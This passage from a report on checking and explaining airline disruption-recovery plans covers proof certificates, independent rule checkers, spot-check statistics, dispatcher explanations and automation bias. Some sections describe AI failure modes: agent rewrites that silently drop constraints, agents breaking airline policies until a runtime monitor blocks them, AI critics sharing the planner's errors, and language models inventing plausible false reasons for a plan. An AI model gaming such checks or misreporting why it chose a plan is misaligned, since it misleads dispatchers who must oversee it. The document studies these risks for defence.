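This lets the people who understand the rules maintain them. But the planner relies on the airline's file during its search, so the file is not an independent check. If a programmer at the airline types a rest period of 10 hours where the agreement says 11, the planner will produce illegal plans and a check against the file will pass them all. To catch the error, somebody else has to write a second program from the text of the agreement and run it on the final schedule.

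### How close the cost is to the best possible

Suppose a repair costs €480,000 and the planner has proved that no feasible schedule costs less than €450,000. The optimality gap is

(480,000 − 450,000) ÷ 480,000 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

The bound usually comes from an easier version of the problem, such as one where half an aircraft can fly one route and half another. Every real schedule is also allowed in the easier version, so the cheapest solution to that version cannot cost more than the cheapest real schedule. From the bound, the dispatcher knows that more searching could save at most €30,000 and can weigh that against the options that will disappear in the next ten minutes.

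The gap doesn't show whether the cost estimates are right. Suppose €200,000 of the €480,000 is an estimate of future bookings lost from annoyed passengers, and the planner rejected a €520,000 plan that included only €40,000 for lost bookings. If annoyed passengers really cost the airline twice as much as it assumed, the chosen plan costs €680,000 and the rejected one €560,000. The airline would have picked a plan that was €120,000 more expensive, even though the 6.25% gap was correct.

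Costs can also be wrong because they leave something out. Davies and colleagues explain that, without a correction, the Schedule Optimizer would pack the most fuel-efficient aircraft's day as full as possible and leave little slack for delays. They added a penalty on the time between flights that favours either a few minutes of buffer or a gap long enough for the aircraft to take over another's flights. A gap of an hour or two is longer than small delays require but too short to cover for a broken aircraft. The need for this penalty could not have been derived from the old objective by any solver. Davies and colleagues have not measured how much more robust the penalty makes the schedule, because too many other things affect robustness, and they rely mainly on what users tell them.

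### Proofs that another program can check

The bound can be wrong, because solvers are complicated programs. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) tested a method that repeatedly calls an optimiser, using 1,786 problems from many fields. Checkable proofs exposed nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, a commercial solver, on four of the problems, as well as four wrong results from the exact mode of SCIP, another solver. Gurobi rounds numbers, which can cause such errors. SCIP's exact mode avoids rounding, so its errors probably had another cause. Wrong answers were rare, but without a proof a user would have had no sign of them.

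A certifying algorithm returns its answer with evidence that a simpler program can check. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) traces the idea to McConnell and colleagues and notes that the main contest for solvers of logical yes-or-no problems has required such proofs for about a decade.

A small example shows how a proof can replace a search. Three evening flights, A, B and C, overlap, and only one crew is left. Let a equal 1 if the airline cancels flight A and 0 if it flies, and likewise b and c. The crew can fly at most one of any two flights, so

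a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5. The number of cancellations is a whole number, so it must be at least 2. A plan that cancels exactly two flights is therefore the best possible. A checker can confirm this by repeating one addition, one division and one rounding, without listing the alternatives.

VeriPB, a proof format and checking program, uses steps like these and some more powerful ones. A second program, CakePB, then rechecks a more detailed version of the proof. CakePB's developers have mathematically verified the program down to its machine code. A proof in this format can also show that the lowest possible cost lies between two values, so in principle it could certify a limit on how far the best schedule found is from optimal when a search stops early.

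The time needed to write and check a proof varies a lot. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, tested problems from a 2024 solver competition. For the solver RoundingSat, writing the proof added a median of 2.7% to the running time, and checking it took a median of 1.43 times as long as solving, and 19 times as long in the worst case. Ihalainen and colleagues, using a different method, report 10.7% for writing and 5.88 times for checking. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median of 19% for writing on a related type of problem and describes the checking overhead as too high for practical use.

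If a search takes ten minutes, checking would take about 14 minutes at one median and about 59 minutes at the other. Either would be fast enough for an audit or a plan that the software prepares overnight, but too slow for a flight that leaves in half an hour.

Current tools also cover only part of what an airline needs. Koops and colleagues handle only problems made of yes-or-no choices and linear rules. They hope their work will lead to practical proofs for mixed-integer programming, which Lufthansa's solvers use heavily. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends the approach to proving that a sequence of actions has the lowest possible cost. A proof for a complete airline repair, with three solvers and the airline's own crew code, probably won't be possible soon.

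Proofs may become useful sooner for changes to the planner. Engineers often rewrite an optimisation model to make it faster, and AI agents can now do this too. A rewrite that drops a constraint may look like a success because the model solves more quickly. In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares the old and new models. Each rewrite must come with two procedures, one in each direction, that turn any feasible solution of one model into a feasible solution of the other at no greater cost. If both procedures are valid, the two models have the same best cost. The checker certified AI-made rewrites of all 240 models in a standard collection, with a median time of 0.312 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates in a separate test. The timings exclude producing the certificates. The method assumes the old model is correct, so if that model had the wrong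 rest rule, a certified rewrite will have it too.

### Checking inputs, and what a spot check can find

Software can flag a crew record that nobody has updated for six hours, but it cannot detect an error that appears in every database.

A natural response is to have a person inspect a random sample of the plan, but this works badly for rare faults. Suppose a plan changes 100 rotations, 2 of the changes are faulty, and a dispatcher inspects 10 at random. The chance that the sample misses both is

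(90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99) ≈ 0.81.

So about four times in five, the dispatcher misses both faults in the plan. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the dispatcher would have to inspect 78 rotations. At two minutes each, that takes more than two and a half hours.

Random samples are much better at finding widespread trouble. If an outdated crew file has caused errors in 30 of the 100 rotations, a random sample of 10 misses all of them only about 2% of the time. Phoning a few randomly chosen crews is therefore a reasonable way to test whether the crew data as a whole can be trusted. At Southwest, such calls might have shown early on that the records no longer matched reality.

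Targeting inspections helps find rare faults. Suppose software can narrow the suspects to 20 rotations, such as those with recently edited records or very tight connections. If both faults are among them, inspecting 10 of the 20 misses both only 24% of the time. This approach depends on somebody guessing correctly what makes a rotation suspicious, so a few random inspections are worth keeping as well, since they can turn up faults that nobody thought to look for.

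### When the planner and the checker share a mistake

A checker cannot catch an error it shares with the planner. If a new agreement cuts the longest duty allowed from 13 hours to 12 and the airline updates neither program, the planner can build a duty of 12½ hours and the checker will approve it. The dispatcher then sees a plan that has passed every test. Shared data can cause the same problem. If the district's figure of 60 seconds per stop was right, a checker using AlphaRoute's 30 seconds would have approved routes that no driver could complete on time.

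Writing the second program separately, from the original text of the rules, removes some of these shared mistakes. When the two programs disagree about a schedule, somebody has to go back to the text and may find that the rule is ambiguous. But two programmers can misread an unclear clause in the same way, and separate code does not catch errors in a database that both programs use. Comparing the plan's assumptions with what actually happened is a stronger test. For example, last month's tracking data can show whether buses spent as long at stops as the planner assumed.

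An airline that keeps two versions of its crew rules has to pay to update both after each new agreement. It may be sensible to start by duplicating only the rules whose violation would be dangerous or illegal, and to leave preferences to a single program.

### Did the software really beat the controller by $200,000?

Lufthansa's comparison between the disruption solver and an experienced controller shows how easily these questions can be confused. The suite's own costing tool scored both plans, and the solver, unlike the controller, had searched for plans that do well on that measure. Davies and colleagues say that controllers had never had a full view of a flight's operating costs before the suite arrived. A controller with ten years' experience may well have been trying to protect something else, such as the next morning's departures.

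The result also depends on the assumption that every passenger claims full compensation. In an invented case, the software's plan saves €300,000 in compensation but costs €90,000 more in hotels and other expenses, for a net saving of €210,000. If only 30% of passengers claim, the compensation saving falls to €90,000 and the advantage disappears. Nobody can know the true percentage soon afterwards, because European rules give passengers several years to claim. The airline can also fly only one of the two plans, so the cost of the other will always be an estimate.

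The anecdote is decent evidence that the solver can find plans a person would miss, at least by the airline's own measure of cost, but weak evidence that the plan was better for the airline. A single case also cannot show what is typical. A fairer test would fix the cost assumptions in advance, use several dozen consecutive disruptions, and ask controllers from another shift to judge the plans without knowing whether the solver or a person made them.

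Davies and colleagues also report that the Schedule Optimizer had saved 8.5 million Swiss francs in fuel and in landing, parking and handling fees by January 2025. That claim is easier to test because these costs eventually appear on invoices.

### Language-model planners with an outside validator

Because a language model can overlook a rule, its plans need outside checking even more than an optimiser's do.

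*PlanningBench* (2026) contains 467 planning and scheduling tasks, each with a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting met 92% of the requirements, but only 63% of its plans met all of them. On tasks with 15 or more requirements, only 40% did. Another language model graded the plans, so the scores contain some error, and newer models will probably do better. But small error rates add up in a large plan. If a model makes 100 changes, gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 37% of its plans will be free of errors.

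*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. The plans mostly failed because they ignored preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an action is possible, such as an aircraft being at the airport it is due to leave. The agents did not inspect the current state first, even when they could. The study's main recommendation is to add a validator, a program that steps through the plan and blocks any action that is impossible at that point.

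The closest of these experiments to disruption recovery concerns travellers' itineraries. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 500 cases in which a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. Some cases had no valid repair, and the right answer to those was to refuse.

| Method | Correct results | Share of the old plan kept |
|---|---|---|
| A language model extracts the requirements and a constraint solver builds a new plan | 84.6–97.0%, depending on the model | about 65% |
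| A conventional repair tool, with no language model | 96.8% | about 93% |
| A language model edits the old plan directly | 67.0–88.6%, depending on the model | about 92% |

Pairing the language model with a solver helped on average, but the conventional tool did about as well as the best pairing. Results varied widely between pairings. The solver was the same each time, so the differences came from how the language model extracted the requirements. If the model misreads a requirement, the solver can still produce a plan that satisfies the misread version perfectly. The new plans kept less of the old one because the solver's objective did not include staying close to it. In an operations centre, every unnecessary change means another message to a crew. However, the plans tested were trips for individual travellers, which are far smaller than an airline's schedule.

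When an agent can act as well as plan, the timing of the check matters. *Soteria* (2026) tested agents on an airline benchmark that required them to follow written policies. Verifying their plans in advance reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 for one model and from 27 to 24 for another. Splitting the plans into smaller parts and adding a monitor that enforced the rules while the agent worked eliminated violations for both models. Even then, the agents completed only about 60% of the tasks. The equivalent for a scheduling agent would be a validator that checks every change before it reaches the live schedule.

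### A second AI as critic

A validator can test only rules that somebody has written down. People may be tempted to have another language model check the rest, or to ask the planner to criticise its own work.

The evidence on whether models can improve their plans through self-criticism is mixed. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had models from October 2024 check the preconditions of each action in their plans and try again if they found a fault. This raised one model's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% on a block-stacking puzzle, but only from 18.9% to 32.8% on a harder task, moving packages between cities by truck and plane. Earlier work by Stechly and colleagues, as summarised in *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), found that self-criticism can make plans worse and that the gains come from a sound outside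 verifier. The results may differ partly because Bohnet and colleagues had the model imitate a validator step by step. When the preconditions are written down that clearly, an ordinary program can test them exactly.

The main objection to an AI critic is that it may be wrong in the same cases as the planner. *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study, makes this point about judges built on the same model as the agent they assess. Using a different company's model for the critic may not solve this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

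The effect is large. If two critics are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08² = 0.64% of cases, or about 1 in 156. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%,

or about 1 in 21. Hossain and colleagues express the same loss as an effective number of judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Their three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten weaker judges, with a correlation of 0.21, as about 3.5.

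*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found little difference in shared errors between leading models from the same company and those from different companies. Neither study tested schedules, so the exact figures may not carry over. Asking the models to look for contradictions does not remove the problem either, because a self-consistent shared error leaves none to find, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

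An AI critic can still be useful if its objections count for more than its approvals. An objection such as "this crew's hotel is two hours from the airport" is easy to check, and wastes only a minute if it is wrong. An approval from a model that resembles the planner adds little, and should not replace the independent checker or the phone call to the hangar. Mixing stronger and weaker models makes their errors more independent, but on one of the two test sets a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how much the models' errors overlap on a small set of examples with trusted answers. An operations centre could use a few hundred past plans whose faults are now known, and count the faults that both the planner and its critic missed.

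## Getting explanations a dispatcher can act on

A plan can pass every check and still look wrong to the dispatcher who has to issue it. It may cancel a flight the dispatcher would have kept, or move a crew for no obvious reason. A dispatcher with ten minutes to decide usually wants to know what changed, why the plan cancels this flight and not that one, what would make their own option possible, or what the plan depends on. An explanation of how the optimiser works is of little use to them. Software can answer all four questions, but each needs a different calculation.

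In an invented example, an airline has three flights left to run from its hub, to Hamburg, Prague and Rome, and two crews to fly them. Each flight is a round trip. No flight can leave before its planned time, a crew needs 50 minutes between flights, and both crews must finish by 22:00.

| Flight | Planned departure | Time out and back | Crew | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 15:00 | 3 h | 1 | €70,000 |
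| Prague | 18:50 | 2 h 30 min | 1 | €42,000 |
| Rome | 16:00 | 4 h | 2 | €90,000 |

Fog in Hamburg then holds the first flight until 16:00. Crew 1 will be back at 19:00 and could leave for Prague at 19:50, but would finish at 22:20, 20 minutes past the limit. The planner proposes cancelling the Prague flight. Its plan costs €48,000, with €42,000 for the cancellation and €6,000 for the Hamburg delay.

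### What changed?

A difference list answers this. The software matches each flight in the new plan with the same flight in the old one, compares the time, aircraft, crew and status, and prints only what differs. Here the list has three lines:

- Hamburg leaves at 16:00 instead of 15:00.
- Prague does not fly.
- Crew 1 finishes at 19:00 instead of 21:20.

The software also has to compare the new plan with the right old one, which depends on who is reading. Crews need to see every difference from the plan they last received. If a dispatcher has just read 40 changes and the planner runs again, they need to see the three differences from the version they read. An operations centre therefore needs both lists, preferably with the changes that take effect soonest at the top.

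A difference list gives no reasons, and it cannot show a change the planner should have made but didn't. If the Rome captain has called in sick and nobody has recorded it, Rome will not appear on the list. But the list is hard to get wrong, because it only compares two files. It also works with any planner, including a language-model agent whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

### Why cancel Prague and not Hamburg?

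A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" The software adds the dispatcher's alternative as a constraint, in this case that the Prague flight must operate, then solves the problem again with everything else unchanged and compares the two plans.

The cheapest plan that keeps Prague cancels Hamburg and has Crew 1 fly to Prague on time. It costs €70,000 in total, which is €22,000 more than the proposal, because cancelling Hamburg adds €70,000, while keeping Prague saves €42,000 and avoiding the Hamburg delay saves €6,000. Cancelling Rome instead would bring the total to €96,000. The dispatcher can now dispute specific figures.

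In a large network, forcing one flight back in can change the plan in dozens of unrelated places, which makes the comparison hard to read. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, deal with this by penalising differences from the original plan. Written for costs, their method minimises

α · C(x′) + β · Σ_i |x′_i − x_i|

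where x is the original plan, x′ is the plan with the alternative forced in, and C is the cost. Each x_i is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether crew 1 flies to Prague, so the sum counts the choices that differ. A large α gives the cheapest plan containing the alternative, and a large β gives the most similar one.

The choice of setting matters more for some problems than for others. Zehtabi and colleagues asked 100 questions about each of four kinds of small problem. For a packing problem, the two settings gave equally good plans with the same number of changes in 67 cases. For vehicle routing, the closest of the four to an airline's problem, they did so in only 9. The most similar plan is easier to read, but it can make the dispatcher's option look more expensive than it has to be, so a fair answer to "is my option worse?" uses the cheapest plan.

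Speed is the other practical concern. *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations for the workforce scheduling and routing problem* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) describes work with DecisionBrain, a French company whose clients ask questions like "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?" Users fill in a question template, and the software tests changes such as inserting, exchanging or reordering tasks. Fast algorithms answered the narrower questions, mostly within 0.3 seconds. The broader questions needed an optimiser, which answered more than half of them in under 1.2 seconds but left between 9% and 30%, depending on the template, unanswered after the 15-second limit.

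To save time, software can test forcing each cancelled flight back into the plan while the dispatcher reads the difference list. It can run these tests on separate computers, so that most of the answers are ready when the dispatcher asks.

Planners like Lufthansa's almost always stop searching at a time limit, so both plans are only the best found so far, and the difference between their costs could be an accident of the search. A lower bound can show that the alternative really is more expensive. Let c be the cost of the proposed plan and L′ a proven lower bound on the cost of any plan that includes the alternative. If L′ is greater than c, the alternative costs at least L′ − c more. In the example c is €48,000, so with a bound of €65,000, keeping Prague would cost at least €17,000 more. With a bound of €45,000, there might be a plan that keeps Prague and is cheaper than the proposed one.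 Occasionally the second search will find a cheaper plan than the first, and the dispatcher's question will have improved the schedule.

### What would make my option possible?

Suppose the dispatcher wants to fly all three. The software adds that as a constraint, solves again and reports that no feasible schedule exists. This is correct but unhelpful, because the dispatcher needs to know which constraints are in the way. A conflict set shows this. It is a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but removing any one of them makes the rest compatible.

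The standard way to find one is to remove constraints one at a time. If the remaining constraints still conflict, the removed constraint was irrelevant and stays out. If the remaining constraints can all be met, the removed constraint was part of the conflict and goes back in. The table applies this to the example, treating the flying times and the 50 minutes between flights as fixed.

| Constraint removed | Can the others all hold? | Result |
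|---|---|---|
| Rome aircraft reaches the hangar by 23:30 | No | Stays out |
| Both crews get 10 hours' rest before 10:00 tomorrow | No | Stays out |
| Hamburg must fly | Yes, with one flight for each crew | Goes back |
| Prague must fly | Yes, with one flight for each crew | Goes back |
| Rome must fly | Yes, with one flight for each crew | Goes back |
| Crew 1 finishes by 22:00 | Yes, crew 1 flies Hamburg and Prague | Goes back |
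| Crew 2 finishes by 22:00 | Yes, crew 2 flies Hamburg and Prague | Goes back |

The five remaining constraints together mean that two crews cannot fly these three flights and both finish by 22:00. The dispatcher can stop worrying about the hangar. Dropping any one of the five would resolve this conflict, though a real network may have others.

The method is fast enough for live use, at least on problems of moderate size. Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem*, studied teams that move aircraft parts around an Airbus site, with an average of 68 tasks in an eight-hour shift. They simulated 4,663 disruptions, such as storms and absent teams. On average, a quick algorithm that accepts any conflict set took 1.1 seconds and returned 4.6 constraints. Searching for the smallest conflict set took about twice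 as long and failed to finish in 6% of cases. It reduced the average only to 4.4 constraints, so the quick method is the better choice for a dispatcher.

A conflict set shows what is in the way but not how far it would have to move. For that, the software can look for the smallest change that makes the option feasible. Let e₁ and e₂ be extra minutes of duty for the two crews. The software minimises

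e₁ + e₂

on condition that all three flights operate and each crew k finishes by 22:00 plus e_k minutes. The answer is 20 minutes for one crew and none for the other. Hamburg and Prague would each run an hour late, at a cost of €6,000 and €4,000. The total of €10,000 is €38,000 less than the proposed plan, so the dispatcher now knows what those 20 minutes are worth.

But the dispatcher may not be allowed to use them. If the duty limit is a legal one, an explanation that relies on stretching it is useless or worse, so the search should change only what somebody in the operations centre can influence. Varying the Hamburg departure instead shows that leaving at 15:40 would let crew 1 finish at exactly 22:00. The dispatcher can phone air traffic control and ask for that time, knowing the plan would have no buffer left.

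The number of tasks the software removes after a disruption can depend heavily on what it is allowed to change. When Bleukx and colleagues let it only remove tasks or waive the requirement that certain tasks go to the same team, it removed an average of 6.3 tasks, compared with only one when it could also move start times within their permitted windows.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) notes that a computer can generally test a particular "what if" much more easily than it can find the smallest change, and recommends using both methods. A dispatcher who already has an idea, such as calling in a standby crew at 19:00, should test it. The paper also notes that the smallest change can be tiny, or even zero. The two plans are then practically tied, and the dispatcher can choose between them based on factors the objective leaves out.

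Lerouge and colleagues built explanations of this "how could I get that?" kind for mobile workers in *Counterfactual Explanations for Workforce Scheduling and Routing Problems*. They later suggested showing users why an option fails first, and then what would make it work. This order seems right for a control room, because the second calculation is often slower and the dispatcher may not need it.

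### What does the plan depend on?

All of these explanations describe the planner's model, which can be wrong. Suppose the €42,000 for cancelling Prague is based on 40 passengers getting seats on another airline's 21:00 flight, and each passenger left without a seat would cost a further €600. If the other airline has just sold all 40 seats, cancelling Prague costs €66,000 and the whole plan €72,000, so cancelling Hamburg would be cheaper. A dispatcher who acted on the contrastive explanation would have cancelled the wrong flight, even though the explanation was right about the planner's figures.

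Southwest's breakdown in December 2022 shows the same problem on a large scale. Software could have produced a consistent explanation for assigning a crew that was stuck in another city.

The best defence is to show the dispatcher which inputs the plan is most sensitive to. For each important input, the software works out how far it can change before another plan becomes cheaper or the current one breaks a constraint. In the example, the cost of cancelling Prague can rise by €22,000 before another plan becomes cheaper, so losing 37 of the 40 seats would change the answer. Rome could leave two hours late, and Hamburg a further three hours late, before either crew reached its limit. The dispatcher should therefore spend the next minute checking the seats rather than the flight times. The list should also give each input's source and age, since a seat count from two minutes ago deserves more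 trust than one from two hours ago.

Uncertainty is probably best put in words. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype on 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. One screen showed forecasts of staffing needs and absences as lines, with shaded bands for uncertainty. Participants scored 0.94 out of 1 at picking out the days that needed action, but only 0.38 at finding the days with the least uncertainty and 0.31 at finding those with the most. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of looking at its width, and a short note on how to read it did not fix this. Their confidence in their decisions also fell, from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. A sentence such as "cancelling Hamburg becomes cheaper if 37 of these 40 seats go" needs no chart, although Rollwagen and colleagues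 did not test that format.

### Plans with fewer changes

Sometimes a planner helps a dispatcher most by producing a plan that needs less explaining. Every change takes time to read, and someone then has to tell the crew, gate staff or hangar staff about it.

Lufthansa's two optimisers handle this differently. The Schedule Optimizer, which re-plans the coming days, starts from an assignment with legal crews, limits how many flights may switch to a different type of aircraft, and gradually raises that limit. This is mainly for speed, because a different type usually needs a different crew, so a plan with few switches is more likely to have a legal one. Davies and colleagues add that the search finds plans with fewer changes sooner, and that these are easier for controllers to carry out.

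The disruption solver has no such limit, although its search starts close to the existing schedule. Its crew component typically penalizes changes, because crews dislike them and a controller has to review and implement each one. Davies and colleagues keep this penalty very small, so the solver reduces crew changes only when doing so leaves passengers and aircraft operations no worse off.

Keeping a new schedule close to the old one narrows the planner's search. Davies and colleagues say that a narrower search usually produces worse partial plans, but they do not publish how much worse. An operations centre can measure its own loss by running the planner with several limits at once. The costs below are invented, and the reading times allow two minutes for each change.

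| Most changes allowed | Cost of the best plan found | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €520,000 | 10 min |
| 10 | €470,000 | 20 min |
| 20 | €455,000 | 40 min |
| No limit (the plan makes 43) | €450,000 | 1 h 26 min |

Going from 5 changes to 10 saves €50,000 and adds ten minutes of reading. Going from 20 to 43 saves €5,000 and adds 46 minutes, by which time some of the flights will have left. Most dispatchers would choose 10 or 20, and the table shows them what that choice costs.

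Somebody also has to decide what counts as a change. Bleukx and colleagues repaired each disrupted schedule with several orders of priority. When keeping tasks with their original teams was the top priority, the repair moved an average of 8 tasks to another team and shifted 23 start times. When keeping start times was the top priority, it moved 23 tasks and shifted 18 start times. Both versions dropped about one task. Which repair is easier to carry out depends on the workplace. A team may barely notice a five-minute shift, while handing a task to another team means telling both teams.

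A limit on changes makes sense only while the existing schedule is worth saving. Southwest recovered by abandoning its schedule and cutting most of its flights for three days. A planner with such a limit would have kept searching through schedules too similar to the old one to fix the problem.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Researchers have mostly measured whether people like explanations. The software in *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) generated explanations of why a work schedule had not met an employee's preferences, and people at J.P. Morgan rated them above explanations written by humans. In a survey for *Explainability in AI-based shift scheduling*, most respondents found the explanations understandable, though they disagreed about which kind they preferred. Neither result shows that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

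Zehtabi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 207 computer science students. Each student saw two or three solutions that treated them badly, followed by an explanation. Some were told the difference in overall quality, some got a full list of what would change if they had their way, and some got only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". On the vehicle-routing problem, average satisfaction was 2.1 out of 5 before any explanation, 2.9 after the full explanation, and 2.0 after the apology. The desire to complain fell from 3.9 to 2.9 after the full explanation and to 3.6 after the apology. In a second study, with 40 students and graduates, contrastive explanations reduced the desire to complain more than smallest-change explanations did on one problem, and the two reduced it about equally on another.

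The comparison with the apology is a strength because it shows that the content of the explanation made a difference. But reducing people's desire to complain is an odd goal for an operations centre, where complaints often reveal bad inputs. Principals in Louisville complained about their bus routes in July, and they were right. The study did not test whether students would still object to a faulty solution, so it cannot show whether the explanation informed them or merely persuaded them.

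In the nurse-scheduling study, which comes closer to this question, Rollwagen and colleagues showed each participant six suggested shift changes with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Most participants who engaged with the reasons called them useful. Yet they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was practically the same. Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with reasons on the screen, the typical share of viewing time spent on the schedule itself fell from 71% to 64%, while the share on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%.

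Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. They compare this to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust simply by being present. That is plausible, but with 16 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. It also didn't assess whether the accepted suggestions were good, so the lost viewing time may have done no harm. The reasons were much less detailed than a contrastive explanation, since they included no alternatives or trade-offs. The result is a good argument against short reassuring labels but provides little evidence about richer explanations.

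Only one of these studies measured the quality of people's schedules. Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, asked 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utilities, to repair faulty work schedules. The employees did half the questions by hand and half with a tool that drew the schedule, listed possible improvements and explained what was wrong. They got 54% of answers right by hand and 74% with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

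This is a large improvement on a realistic task, but the explanations may not have caused it. The tool also did the calculations and suggested the moves, and no group used it without the explanations. For the schedules, the tool's own tests also determined which answers counted as correct.

Participants did badly on two questions, for reasons that matter to dispatchers. On one, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best available, and everyone who used it gave an answer that was optimal only by the tool's standards. On the other, a job needed two instruments that different workers held. The solution was to move an instrument, but the tool kept suggesting moving the job, which could not help, and only 29% of participants found a correct schedule. An explanation that covers only some of the possible remedies can lead people to miss the one that works.

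A better test would give dispatchers a mix of sound and faulty plans, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they accept. Until someone runs such a test, the main argument for contrastive explanations and conflict sets is that they give the dispatcher a cost, a constraint or a fact that he or she can check.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Lerouge and colleagues use fixed templates to turn the optimiser's numbers into sentences. The wording is stiff, but it can include only what the calculation found. *RouteExplainer* (2024), a system for vehicle routes, also fixes the alternative and solves again, but has a language model write up the comparison. The paper's reason is that templates need complicated branching to read well, while a language model needs only simple instructions.

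The model may add a reason that played no part in the planner's decision. Suppose the planner cancelled the Prague flight because it could rebook 40 people cheaply. Prague also has the fewest passengers of the three flights, and the model writes that the planner cancelled it for that reason. The passenger count is correct and the explanation sounds sensible, so a dispatcher who believed it would see no need to check the seats. This risk is an inference from language models' tendency to produce plausible text, and how often they make this mistake with schedules is unknown.

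A program can easily catch some errors by checking that every flight, time and amount in the text also appears in the optimiser's output, and the screen can show those figures beside the text. Catching a false reason requires running the planner again. If the software removes the 40 seats and solves again, the planner cancels Hamburg, even though Prague still has the fewest passengers. Passenger numbers therefore cannot be the whole reason. Such tests are too slow to run on every sentence during a disruption, but an operations centre could run them on past cases before letting a language model write live explanations.

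If a language-model agent made the plan itself, there may be no objective to solve again. The dispatcher can ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer may not describe how it reached the plan. The difference list still works, and a separate optimiser using the airline's own costs can still price the dispatcher's alternative. This will show the dispatcher whether keeping Prague would be cheaper, but not why the agent cancelled it.

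## Making a dispatcher's approval a real decision

A dispatcher usually finishes reviewing a plan and its explanation by clicking "accept". The click counts as oversight only if the dispatcher could realistically have refused. To have that option, they need enough time to examine the plan, information that might change their mind, the authority to say no, and another plan to use instead. The log records the click in the same way whether or not they had these.

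Suppose a planner sends a dispatcher 40 changes at 14:00, and the earliest takes effect at 14:10. At two minutes a change, the dispatcher can examine five before then. If the only alternative to accepting all 40 is to repair the schedule by hand in the same ten minutes, the dispatcher will almost certainly accept them and be responsible for 35 changes that nobody has read.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. It argues that an overseer needs to understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Good explanations help with understanding, while control depends partly on the software. A dispatcher who can only accept or refuse all 40 changes together can't easily act on a doubt about one of them. It is better to let the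 dispatcher release the urgent changes and hold the rest, provided the independent checker tests the partial plan first, since part of a feasible repair may not be feasible on its own.

Even a dispatcher with time and authority may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent judgement. The most relevant experiments are about 30 years old and concern the routes of single flights.

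### What happened when the software suggested a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which an aircraft in flight had bad weather ahead. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The study randomly split them into three groups of ten, and each group used a different version of a planning program.

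- **Sketching only:** the pilot drew a route point by point, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Suggestions on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the program displayed a route as soon as the case opened. The pilot could still use the other tools.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's automatic suggestion was poor. It routed the aircraft east, between two severe storms that could have grown together, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who only sketched.

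These groups are so small that a gap at least as large as four against one would appear about 30% of the time even if the automatic suggestion made no difference. The first case gives firmer evidence that the program's design changed how pilots thought. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 took the program's route, which passed close to a storm. Of the ten sketchers, only two took that route, and six chose one that stayed further from the storm. All these routes were acceptable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

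Layton and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to what the pilots had to do. To draw the next leg, a sketcher zoomed in on the map, saw how close the short route came to the storm, and wondered what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a national map and saw that it avoided the weather. Everyone had access to the same data, but only the sketchers had to look closely at the area where the route passed near the storm.

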